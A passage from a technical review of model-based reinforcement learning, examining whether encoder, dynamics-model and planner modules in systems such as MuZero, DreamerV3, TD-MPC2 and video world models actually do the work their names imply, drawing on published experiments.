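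Off-policy evaluation means judging one policy from data that another collected. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) observes that researchers had studied state abstraction extensively for learning policies but hardly at all for this purpose, and it sets out separate conditions for when information is irrelevant to an evaluation. It also argues that a suitable abstraction can make evaluation more accurate by reducing the mismatch between the situations that the two policies visit. But an abstraction that keeps enough information to find the best policy may not keep enough to judge another one. This matters for planners because they have to judge actions that the agent may not usually take.

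### What MuZero learns about unfamiliar actions

MuZero was published in 2020, and researchers have examined its dynamics model unusually closely. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulated path at a time. The encoder supplies the root of the tree, the dynamics model adds each new latent state, and other modules predict a value and a policy for each state. After a set number of simulations, MuZero chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

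He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, set out how training shapes these latent states. Training takes a stretch of real experience and runs the dynamics model through the same actions for several steps. At each step the loss compares three predictions with their targets:

- *Reward*: the target is the reward that the agent actually received.
- *Policy*: the target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.
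- *Value*: the target is the discounted sum of the next n rewards, plus the search's own estimate of the value at the end of those n steps.

These errors adjust all the modules together. The policy term puts information about decisions directly into the latent state, because a module must be able to read the search's preferred actions from every latent state, including predicted ones. No term requires a predicted latent state to match the encoder's output for the observation that later arrives. *UniZero* (2024), which proposes a later system, cites earlier visualisations in which the two diverged and says such mismatches make planning unstable.

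MuZero's loss is designed to produce value equivalence, which means that the model predicts values accurately but does not necessarily represent the environment accurately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes the resulting model as value-equivalent because of how it is trained. Jinke He and colleagues tested whether it is. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then measured the value prediction error, which is the absolute difference between the discounted reward that a sequence of actions earns in the real environment and the total that the model predicts for it.

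Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the model was accurate only over short horizons. Its error was close to zero for the shortest sequences and grew with sequence length, although the researchers tested no sequences longer than those used in training (ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). So value equivalence describes the training objective better than it describes the trained model.

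He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This held in all three environments and throughout training, and seemed to become clearer as training went on. He and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent's behaviour became more deterministic. That would fit the corridor example, in which a policy that never varies leaves half of the model's inputs untested.

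Another test paired models and policies from different stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate at evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because deeper search will not find a better policy if the model underestimates its value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

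To see what these errors do to planning, He and colleagues changed the search so that it depended more heavily on the dynamics model. They removed the value predictor from the ends of the simulated paths and used random rollouts in its place. They ran this search with the learned model and with a perfect model of the environment, and in each case with and without the *policy prior*, the action probabilities that the policy module predicts. The prior enters the rule by which the search picks its next action a from a latent state z:

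choose the a with the highest Q(z, a) + c·π(a|z)·√(Σ N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a)).

Here Q(z, a) is the average value found so far for action a, and N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all actions b, π(a|z) is the prior, and c is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. An action with a low prior gets few visits unless its value turns out to be high.

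Without the prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search with the learned model improved on the policy module in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by far less than search with the perfect model did. In Breakout it never beat the policy module.

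The prior therefore saves time and also steers search away from actions whose outcomes the dynamics model would predict badly. The policy module learns to imitate the agent's behaviour, so it favours actions that are common in the data, and the model is most accurate about those. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, where search with the prior stayed closer to the policy module's preferences and made smaller value errors than search without it. A diagram shows the dynamics model informing the choice of action, but the policy also influences which actions the dynamics model evaluates.

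He and colleagues speculate that applying the model several times gives the network a more powerful way to represent values and policies, much as extra layers might. This could explain much of MuZero's success even if planning with the model does little to improve the policy. If so, "dynamics model" would be a poor name for a module that mainly adds computation to the policy and value modules. The experiments are compatible with this idea but don't establish it, and search with the learned model did help in two of the three environments. He and colleagues also caution that their results don't transfer directly to systems with additional losses. They expect that a loss for reconstructing observations, or for keeping successive latent states consistent, might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

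### Decoded boards, possible and impossible

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added such losses to examine the search. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had a decoder, and the Atari agents also had a loss that pulled each predicted latent state towards the encoder's output for the real observation.

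Unlike plain MuZero, these agents were explicitly rewarded in training for keeping the observation recoverable, so success at decoding their latent states doesn't show that the original system keeps as much. Their playing strength was roughly comparable, however. The average score in Breakout was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, and in Ms. Pacman it was 4,529 with the decoder and 3,733 without it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful while leaving performance relatively unchanged.

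The decoder worked best on positions like those the trained agent usually reached. On positions from early in training, it produced blurred or misplaced stones in the board games and left out objects such as the ball in Pong. Errors also accumulated over rollouts. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were less accurate, especially after more than five steps, the length of the rollouts in training.

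Guei and colleagues then decoded a search tree from Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The tree contained impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or further moves after a win. The decoded boards were blurred at these positions, but the predicted values did not degrade in the same way. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, even though the latent state no longer described a legal board. Guei and colleagues take this to mean that information about the outcome passes correctly through the rollout.

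Their explanation of how MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model is that its search ranks actions by the mean value of many predicted states. The error in that mean is the average of the individual errors, which can be small even when those errors are large. In Go, the errors fell on both sides of the true value, and averages over 15 or 30 steps were considerably more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, the errors stayed bounded but were consistently biased in one direction, so averaging made no significant difference.

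Guei and colleagues describe this as planning that corrects the model's mistakes. They argue that the search still converges on the best action, but this depends on the average error shrinking towards zero, which they assume based on their own measurements. They measured the averages along moves from real games, and He and colleagues found that the model is most accurate on such familiar moves, so the errors may cancel less reliably in branches that the agent would rarely play.

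Performance under longer searches gives a more direct check. Play in Go and Gomoku improved with more simulations, while Pong scores stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated along deeper paths.

Kim's 2026 taxonomy groups two later systems, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, with MuZero as value-equivalent. Their models may share MuZero's weakness on unfamiliar behaviour, but measurements on MuZero cannot show how severe it is in these systems, because extra losses and different data could change the result.

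### What encoders keep for an actor and for a critic

When an actor and a critic share an encoder, their gradients push it toward different representations. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference by giving the actor and the critic separate encoders. They define an optimal representation as one that permits the lowest possible loss with the fewest latent states.

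Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor's optimal representation has just two latent states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject, which puts it on the bottom rung of the ladder. The critic's optimal representation has one latent state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts remain. An agent that received only the critic's latent state couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, so it would do best to reject everything, since accepting a defective part ends the run.

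Trained networks moved towards these extremes. Garcin and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and estimated mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For agents trained with PPO, a common actor-critic method, separate encoders changed the information in the latent state as follows, compared with a shared encoder:

| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
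|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one latent state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| The next latent state | −96% | +324% |

The last two rows matter most for attaching a dynamics model. If a latent state has the Markov property, that state and the chosen action are enough to predict the next latent state. Garcin and colleagues prove that a representation has this property, for the policy that collected the data, if it preserves all the information in both rows. Each encoder gained on one row and lost on the other. The sum of the two measures did not correlate significantly with the agent's performance, so success at the task is little evidence that the encoder's output has the Markov property.

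The rise in the actor's information about future reward is surprising because no value loss reached the actor's encoder. Garcin and colleagues trace the rise to the training data. The critic's estimates influence which actions the actor learns to repeat, and so which situations the agent visits. With separate encoders, the observations contained more information about value, while the fraction of it that the actor's encoder extracted did not change significantly. The critic can therefore still influence the actor's representation when its gradients are blocked.

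Adding a dynamics prediction loss also didn't reliably make the actor's latent state more like a state. When the researchers trained the actor's encoder to help predict dynamics, it generally became more specialised. Information about the connecting action rose, and the other three quantities fell. Agents with separate encoders outperformed agents with a shared one, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. A designer who wants one general-purpose state encoder for every module may therefore have to give up some performance. These results cover three related training methods that learn from data collected by the current policy, and may not extend to other methods.

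Ideally, an actor's final representation reduces the situation to an action, but the earlier layers of a policy network may still describe much of the situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. It had 15 convolutional layers, which process an image as a set of grids called channels. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

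About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested them with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal vector with its value from another input. The most likely action at a crucial junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influenced behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but other information in them had some effect.

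The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, but it sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. When the replacement activations indicated cheese far from the usual corner, the agent could pass it by. This suggests that the channels hold the location of a possible goal rather than the agent's decision about where to go, and that other parts of the network help determine whether the agent pursues that goal.

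The network also represents the cheese outside the eleven channels. Editing all of them steered the agent slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

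## Perception done by the dynamics model, and dynamics held in the encoder

Most of the encoders in the previous section went wrong by leaving information out. An encoder can also keep everything about the agent's situation but record it in a form that the dynamics model has to decode before predicting anything. Or the encoder can work out in advance how the situation will unfold, which leaves the dynamics model almost nothing to compute. The predictions can be exactly right in both cases. The diagram is then wrong only about which module does which work, and people may not notice until they replace one module and keep the other.

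### A condition on two modules at once

Let s be the true state of the environment, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is s. The dynamics model, written f̂, takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call the encoder and the dynamics model *faithful* if they meet two conditions:

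1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
2. r is injective, meaning that it never gives two different states the same latent state.

Under the first condition, encoding a state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding the new state. The second condition rules out any loss of information. Together they are stricter than value equivalence, because they apply to every state and action and don't depend on reward. The signed-distance code for the corridor fails both, because it leaves out how close the agent is to a wall.

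If r is injective, each latent state z that the encoder can produce comes from exactly one true state, r⁻¹(z). Putting that state into the first condition gives

f̂(z, a) = r(f(r⁻¹(z), a)).

So the dynamics model has to recover the true state, apply the environment's rule to it and translate the result back into the encoder's code, which mathematicians call a conjugation. With a plain code, the first and last steps are trivial. If the encoder leaves the state tangled, the dynamics model has to untangle it before applying the rule and tangle it again afterwards. End-to-end training allows either kind of code, so the dynamics model may have to do this extra work. The formula also covers only latent states that the encoder can produce. If an error takes a rollout to a vector that encodes no true state, the formula doesn't limit what the model does next.

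A cart on a track has position p and velocity v. In each step the position grows by the velocity and the velocity grows by the action, so f((p, v), a) = (p + v, v + a). If the cart is at position 2 with velocity 1 and the action is 1, the next state is (3, 2). If the encoder returns position and velocity as they are, the dynamics model only needs to add.

Suppose the encoder instead returns (p, v + p²). This code keeps all the information, because subtracting the square of the first number from the second gives the velocity. The present state becomes (2, 5) and the next becomes (3, 11). To predict the next state, the dynamics model must compute 5 − 2² = 1 to find the velocity, step to position 3 and velocity 2, and then compute 2 + 3² = 11. A single layer of weighted sums can make the prediction exactly from the plain code (p, v), but with the new code the prediction involves fourth powers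 of the position.

An encoder can also do part of the dynamics model's work. If a ball is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared, then after one second it is 15 metres high and rising at 10 metres per second. One encoder could return that height and speed, leaving the dynamics model to calculate the effect of gravity. Another could return the time until the ball lands and its speed on landing, which are 3 seconds and 20 metres per second. The current height and speed can be calculated from these, so this encoder is injective too. The dynamics model then only has to subtract one from the time for each second that passes, because the encoder has already solved the equations of motion.

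All four of these pairs are faithful, so the condition tests whether the encoder and dynamics model together track the environment, but not which computations each one performs.

Designers can train for the first condition without knowing the true state, by penalizing differences between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the next observation. An encoder that gives the same output for every observation would make this prediction trivial, but its latent states would carry no information about the observations. To prevent that, designers add other training objectives, such as reconstructing the observation, predicting rewards or keeping the latent states spread out.

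### Successful agents with inaccurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems that differ in these added losses. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations and predicts rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values but does not reconstruct observations. LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding system, uses no rewards, and the researchers attached a planner to it after training.

The three tasks are deliberately simple. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by moving a cart to which the pole is attached. In Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Three to six numbers describe the true state of each task, and the simulator provides them for checking.

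To measure how well the first condition holds, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define *latent rollout consistency*. They start a rollout at the beginning of a recorded episode and feed it the recorded actions but no further observations. After a set number of steps, they compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the real observations. They do this for 1,000 episodes and calculate R² for each number in the latent state. R² is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the encoder's values from their average. If the encoder's values in three episodes are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 75%. A faithful model scores 100% after any number of steps, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0%.

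An encoder can raise the consistency score by discarding information, which makes its latent states easier to predict, so the researchers also trained probes to read positions and velocities from those states. A low score also doesn't show which module is at fault. To demonstrate this, they gave a CartPole planner the true simulator and added noise to either the dynamics or the encoder, leaving the other exact. Noise in the dynamics didn't change the probes' accuracy, but reward and consistency fell together. Noise in the encoder made the consistency score collapse, although the probes still worked and reward could stay high.

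Among the trained systems, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 solved their tasks even though their consistency was very low, sometimes after just a few predicted steps. Two CartPole versions of TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward despite a large difference in the quality of their rollouts. One earned 865 with a consistency score of 5% at 30 steps, and the other, which received the true state as input, earned 878 with a score of 83.4%.

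*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports a similar pattern. TD-MPC2 earned rewards of 911, 744 and 894 out of 1,000 on Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, with an average consistency of 15.5% over one second. DreamerV3 earned 668, 792 and 899, with an average consistency of 52.3%. Both systems' rollouts were better on Reacher, where the arm stays still unless the agent moves it, than on the other two tasks, where a pole keeps swinging by itself.

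Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two explanations for how an agent can succeed with such rollouts. Its training losses may permit shortcuts that work only for the task. Or its policy and value networks may contain predictive information that compensates for the dynamics model, and here they cite work on recovering world models from value functions. Both are hypotheses, since the experiments did not remove or replace the policy and value networks. A third possibility is that the agent can tolerate errors that would ruin a long rollout, as the planner with the noisy encoder did, because it observes the world again after every action.

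The test episodes, which came from random, smoothly varying actions, may also have lowered the scores. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had learned from their own behaviour, and MuZero's model was least accurate on actions its agent would rarely take. LeWorldModel's training data included 1,000 episodes of the same random kind. But unfamiliar data can't fully explain the scores, because TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both scored above 95% at ten steps on CartPole when they received the true state.

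### Missing velocities and tangled coordinates

Results were worse with images than with state inputs, which suggests that much of the trouble starts with perception. A single image of a cart and pole shows where they are but not how fast they are moving. Probes usually recovered positions with errors 0–7% as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocity errors were 3–22% of the control's, and were much larger for the systems that saw images.

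The researchers therefore retrained the image-based CartPole systems with the true velocities added to the encoder's input. The systems received the velocities only at the start of each test rollout. The table shows consistency at ten steps, with the velocity error in brackets.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% (2.3%) | 97.4% (1.2%) | 100.0% (0.7%) |
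| Images | 63.8% (9.5%) | 29.6% (11.5%) | 96.7% (10.2%) |
| Images and velocity | 37.9% (8.1%) | 80.8% (1.9%) | 99.6% (1.3%) |
| One image only | not tested | 27.7% (130.6%) | 79.4% (130.4%) |
| One image and velocity | not tested | 79.5% (1.8%) | 99.3% (1.3%) |

TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel normally take three frames as input, from which an encoder can estimate velocity. Supplying the velocity directly raised TD-MPC2's score from 29.6% to 80.8%, so a large part of what looked like bad dynamics was incomplete perception. The experiment doesn't completely separate the encoder from the dynamics model, because the researchers retrained both from scratch. Missing velocity also doesn't explain the whole gap, since the version of TD-MPC2 that scored 5% at 30 steps was given the velocity along with one image.

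LeWorldModel's result with a single image shows why the second condition is necessary. Its latent state contained no usable information about velocity, yet its consistency was 79.4%, because the score compares a prediction with the encoder's later output, which also omitted velocity.

Images are also a nonlinear transformation of the state. To study this without losing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the five numbers of CartPole's true state through zero to three fixed, invertible layers before the encoder received them. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a matrix, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. This is close to the tangled cart above, except that the encoder can undo the tangle before passing the state to the dynamics model.

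LeWorldModel's consistency and reward fell together as the number of layers in the transformation grew. The agent solved the task with zero layers and with one, but failed with two. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two. A single layer is only a matrix multiplication, so the failures began as soon as the transformation became nonlinear. The input always contained the whole state, but the encoder did not fully undo the transformation, and the dynamics model did not compensate.

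LeWorldModel's low rewards on images are harder to interpret. With one image and the velocity, it scored 94.4% at 30 steps, but its reward was only 195. The researchers note that 30 steps last well under a second and that swinging the pole up takes longer. The planner may also have lowered the reward. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, find that scoring a plan only by its last predicted state can make such a model look worse than it is, because the planner carries out only the first part of each plan before planning again. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduced this problem by scoring every predicted state and reporting the best result from several planners.

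Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that compounding error, the usual explanation for why long rollouts fail, leaves out what kind of error compounds. In their view, world models tend to imagine motion kinematically, without the forces that cause it. If they are right, the module labelled "dynamics model" often continues a movement without computing its dynamics.

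Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three families of models on simple, deterministic tasks. They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all latent world models fail like this. Simple tasks are an advantage for this purpose, because a system that cannot predict how a pole on a cart will move is unlikely to predict anything more complicated.

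### How the predictor's capacity changes the encoder

An earlier study, *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (Garrido, Assran and colleagues, 2024), varied the capacity of the dynamics model and examined how this affected the encoder. It trained joint-embedding systems called Image World Models. The "actions" in these systems are edits to a picture, such as changing its colours, blurring it or hiding parts of it, and no agent performs them. The encoder receives the edited picture. The predictor receives the encoder's output and a description of the edits, and must produce the latent vectors of the picture before those edits.

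Researchers usually throw the predictor away after this kind of training and keep the encoder for other tasks. Garrido and colleagues instead froze the encoder and adapted the predictor to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared this with other ways of using the same trained system:

| Parts adapted to the new task | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
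| Encoder, with no predictor | 82.9% |
| New predictor with random initial weights, on a frozen encoder | 81.5% |
| Trained predictor, on a frozen encoder | 83.3% |
| Trained predictor and encoder together | 84.4% |

The 1.8-point gap between the two predictors is the most informative result here. Both have the same shape and receive the same vectors, so the trained one has no extra information. It must have learned something in its earlier training about how to use the encoder's code. It may have learned part of r⁻¹, the step in the formula that untangles the latent state, although the study didn't examine the predictor's internals to check.

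Adapting the predictor beat adapting the encoder by only 0.4 points, and a related system with a weaker predictor also reached 83.3% when the researchers adapted its encoder. The gap was wider on a task that requires labelling each region of a picture, where the adapted predictor scored 46.8 and the adapted encoder 44.2.

The predictor's capacity affected whether it learned the edits. Garrido and colleagues had it predict the result of an edit, then ranked 256 edited versions of the picture by how close they were to the prediction. The score is 1 if the correct version always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. On moderately difficult edits, a predictor with 12 layers scored 0.09 and one with 18 layers scored 0.79. Stronger colour changes raised these scores to 0.81 and 0.85, so they helped the 12-layer predictor about as much as six more layers did. A predictor that received no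 information about which edits to reverse scored zero.

The researchers found a corresponding difference between the encoders when they compared one trained with a 12-layer predictor that could not apply the edits and one trained with an 18-layer predictor that could. A linear classifier reached 74.5% on the first encoder's output and 67.5% on the second's. A somewhat more powerful classifier narrowed the gap, reaching 77.0% on the first and 75.1% on the second. When the researchers adapted each system's own predictor, the second system did better, with 83.3% against 81.3% for the first.

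These results fit Garrido and colleagues' explanation. If the predictor is weak, the encoder drops whatever the predictor cannot predict, and what it keeps is easy to read. If the predictor is strong, the encoder can keep more, but in a form that takes more computation to use. So changing the predictor can change what the module named "encoder" does in the trained system, even when the encoder's code and training method stay the same.

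### Physics inside video encoders

Video encoders take in many frames at once, so they could work out motion before any predictor is involved. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information at every layer of two families of encoders, V-JEPA 2 (a joint-embedding system) and VideoMAE-v2 (which learns by filling in hidden pixels). In one experiment, they tested whether probes could distinguish videos of possible events from matching videos of impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or turn into another shape.

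In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than chance. About a third of the way through the encoder, their accuracy rose sharply to around 85–95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so the encoder's physics is easier to read from its middle layers than from the vectors it passes on. The largest VideoMAE-v2 encoder showed a similar rise, but smaller ones did not reliably show it.

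In a further test, on artificial videos of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through. The earlier layers contained some information about direction, but it was scattered across different parts of the picture. In later layers, a probe could read the direction from a single small patch of the video.

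Finding direction or speed in an encoder is unsurprising, because velocity is part of the state. But judging that an event is impossible requires some knowledge of how states follow one another, which in the diagram belongs to the dynamics model. That knowledge could still be shallow, since an encoder might detect that an object has disappeared without being able to predict where a moving object will go.

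To find out which computations matter, Joseph and colleagues ablated part of the encoder's attention, the operation by which each patch draws information from the others. In the layers around the transition, they blocked attention between patches close together in space, time or both. They then used probes to decode the ball's direction and whether events were plausible, where chance accuracy for plausibility is 50%. As a control, they measured how well the encoder classified still images.

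| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches apart in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 steps apart in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 step apart | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 13 patches and 6 steps apart | Below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Moderate ablations damaged the physical information but left the classification of still images almost intact, which is good evidence that nearby attention produces the physical information. The largest ablation damaged everything, so it provides little evidence about physics in particular.

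Blocking attention also affected direction and plausibility differently. A block across three time steps reduced plausibility to near chance, while direction stayed at 0.83. A small block in both space and time almost eliminated information about direction but left some about plausibility. Joseph and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe used parts of the latent space that overlapped no more than random ones would. They conclude that these encoders use separate representations for separate tasks and have no compact physical state that both tasks share.

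In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the output of each encoder layer in turn and tested whether its prediction error was higher on impossible videos than on possible ones. Predictors trained on the middle layers did best, but one trained on the first layer also did well, even though a probe could recover almost no information about plausibility from that layer. The researchers think this predictor probably learned the necessary computation itself, in which case it was doing work otherwise done in the encoder.

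None of this establishes that the predictor originally trained with the encoder relies on the physical information that the probes found. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) doesn't test this either. Alam took the weights of a plausibility probe at layer 5 of a smaller VideoMAE encoder, added them to the encoder's internal vectors and measured the effect with the same probe. Adding a probe's weights to its input raises its score by simple arithmetic, whatever the rest of the network does. Adding them after layer 5 had no effect because the probe's input comes from layer 5. In this encoder, probe accuracy was also almost the same at layer 0 (69.8%) as at layer 5 (70.1%), so there was no sharp transition to explain.

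### The memory that DreamerV3's encoder shares

In DreamerV3 it is hard to say where the encoder ends. *VIGOR* (2026), which modifies the system, describes its world model as a recurrent state-space model. Such a model carries a memory m from one step to the next, alongside a second part of the latent state, z, which it samples at random. Each step has three stages:

- *Memory*: a recurrent network computes the new memory from the previous memory, the previous z and the last action.
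- *Prediction*: another network predicts z from the new memory alone. This is called the prior.
- *Inference*: a third network works out z from the new memory and the current image. This is called the posterior.

A rollout uses the first two stages, since no images are available for the future. Perception uses the first and third. Both therefore use the recurrent network, and the posterior, which does the job of an encoder, receives the dynamics model's output as part of its input.

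DreamerV3's image encoder processes one image at a time. An image of the cart at position 3 shows its position but not its velocity. A probe might still read a velocity of 1 from the latent state, because the memory reflects that the cart was at position 2 one step earlier. Crediting the image encoder with perceiving the velocity would then be misleading. Even the position could come mostly from the memory if the image is blurred. Ablating the recurrent network to test the dynamics model would therefore also remove part of the agent's perception.

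Training connects the two further. One loss moves the prior towards the posterior, so that predictions match what the agent later infers. A second loss moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the inferred state easier to predict. The agent's estimate of the current state can therefore shift towards what the dynamics model predicts.

This arrangement may explain why the added velocity failed to help DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that the posterior received the velocity but the prior did not, which could have created a mismatch. Consistency at ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9% and reward also fell, although they describe the intervention as having no effect. The probe's velocity error only dropped from 9.5% to 8.1%, so most of the added information didn't become easier to read in the latent state.

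### When it matters which module does the work

A shift of work between encoder and dynamics model can be harmless if engineers train the modules together, keep them together and run them in the environment they were trained for. The tangled cart code, for example, gives the same forecasts as the plain one, although the dynamics model needs more capacity and its errors are harder to interpret. Problems start when somebody treats one module as a separate part.

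Replacing the dynamics model is one such case. Suppose the ball moves to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. If the encoder returns height and speed, an engineer only has to change the value of gravity in the dynamics model. But an encoder that returns the landing time will now be wrong, because it assumes Earth's gravity. The code is still injective, so a new dynamics model could in principle recover the height and speed and start again from those. A module that only subtracts one would not be enough, though, and the diagram gives the engineer no reason to look for gravity in the encoder.

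A planner can fail even if the encoder and dynamics model are both faithful. Many planners for joint-embedding systems look for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the latent state of a goal, but faithfulness doesn't require distances in the code to be meaningful. Suppose the goal is for the cart to rest at position 0, which the tangled encoder represents as (0, 0). A cart standing still at position 3 has the code (3, 9), about 9.5 away from the goal. A cart at position 3 with velocity −9 has the code (3, 0), only 3 away. Measured in position and velocity, the two distances are swapped, so the planner would rank the cart that is about to shoot past the goal as closer to it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider met a practical version of this problem. LeWorldModel earned more reward when they decoded its predicted states into physical quantities and measured distances between those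 instead.

Combining modules from different training runs depends on whether the runs learn the same representation. Schmidt and colleagues measured how much of one encoder's output they could recover from another's by shifting, stretching and rotating it. They recovered 99.5% for LeWorldModel, 87.5% for TD-MPC2 and 43.4% for DreamerV3. Even LeWorldModel's encoders would need this adjustment before one could replace another. Agreement between encoders is no evidence about the dynamics model, since LeWorldModel's consistency over a one-second rollout was zero in the same tests.

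## Whether planner modules plan

A forecast affects what an agent does only if some part of the agent compares it with the forecasts for other actions. Diagrams give this job to the planner. Calling a module a planner makes three claims about how it works:

1. *Alternatives*: the module represents at least two courses of action.
2. *Consequences*: it has a prediction of what each course would lead to.
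3. *Choice*: it chooses by those predictions, so changing what it predicts for one course can change which course it picks.

The condition on consequences excludes a table of Q-values. An agent with such a table compares the total expected reward of each action, but the table doesn't record where each action leads. After the motor swap described earlier, the agent would have to relearn all its totals from experience.

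The condition on choice has to hold while the agent is acting. A policy trained to copy a planner's past decisions may take all the same actions, but it fails the condition because editing a prediction would not change its next action. The corridor agent whose last module does not use the predictions it receives also fails.

Researchers often test a planner by building a similar agent without one. If the new agent does as well, it is tempting to conclude that the planner never planned. But three different findings are possible, and people often run them together:

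- *The module is unnecessary*: an agent designed without it performs as well.
- *It is useful for another reason*: it improves performance, but by some route other than comparing alternatives while the agent acts.
- *It performs a different computation*: the trained module does something other than what its name describes.

A planner in the corridor could meet all three conditions and still be unnecessary, because a table with 20 entries takes the same steps.

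### A loop wired for value iteration

*Value Iteration Networks*, by Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), built a planning algorithm into the wiring of a neural network. Value iteration repeats a Bellman update in which the agent takes the best action in every state:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′)].

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The network turns a map into a grid of rewards, one for each cell, and starts with a second grid of values. It then repeats two operations:

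1. *Convolution*: the network slides a small set of weights over both grids and computes a weighted sum of the rewards and values around each cell. It does this once per channel, and each channel is meant to hold the Q-values of one action.
2. *Maximum*: at each cell, the network keeps the largest number across the channels. These numbers are the new values.

After a fixed number of passes, a final layer converts the channel values at the agent's cell into action probabilities. Each operation is differentiable, so training can use errors in the final action to adjust every weight in the loop.

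Suppose the goal is in cell 4 of the corridor. The channel for "right" adds the reward in the next cell to the right to 0.9 times that cell's value, and the channel for "left" does the same for the next cell to the left. Starting from values of zero, the first pass gives cells 3 and 5 a value of 1. The second gives cell 2 a value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 a value of 0.81. Each pass extends the nonzero values one cell further from the goal, so a network with too few passes cannot direct an agent that starts far away.

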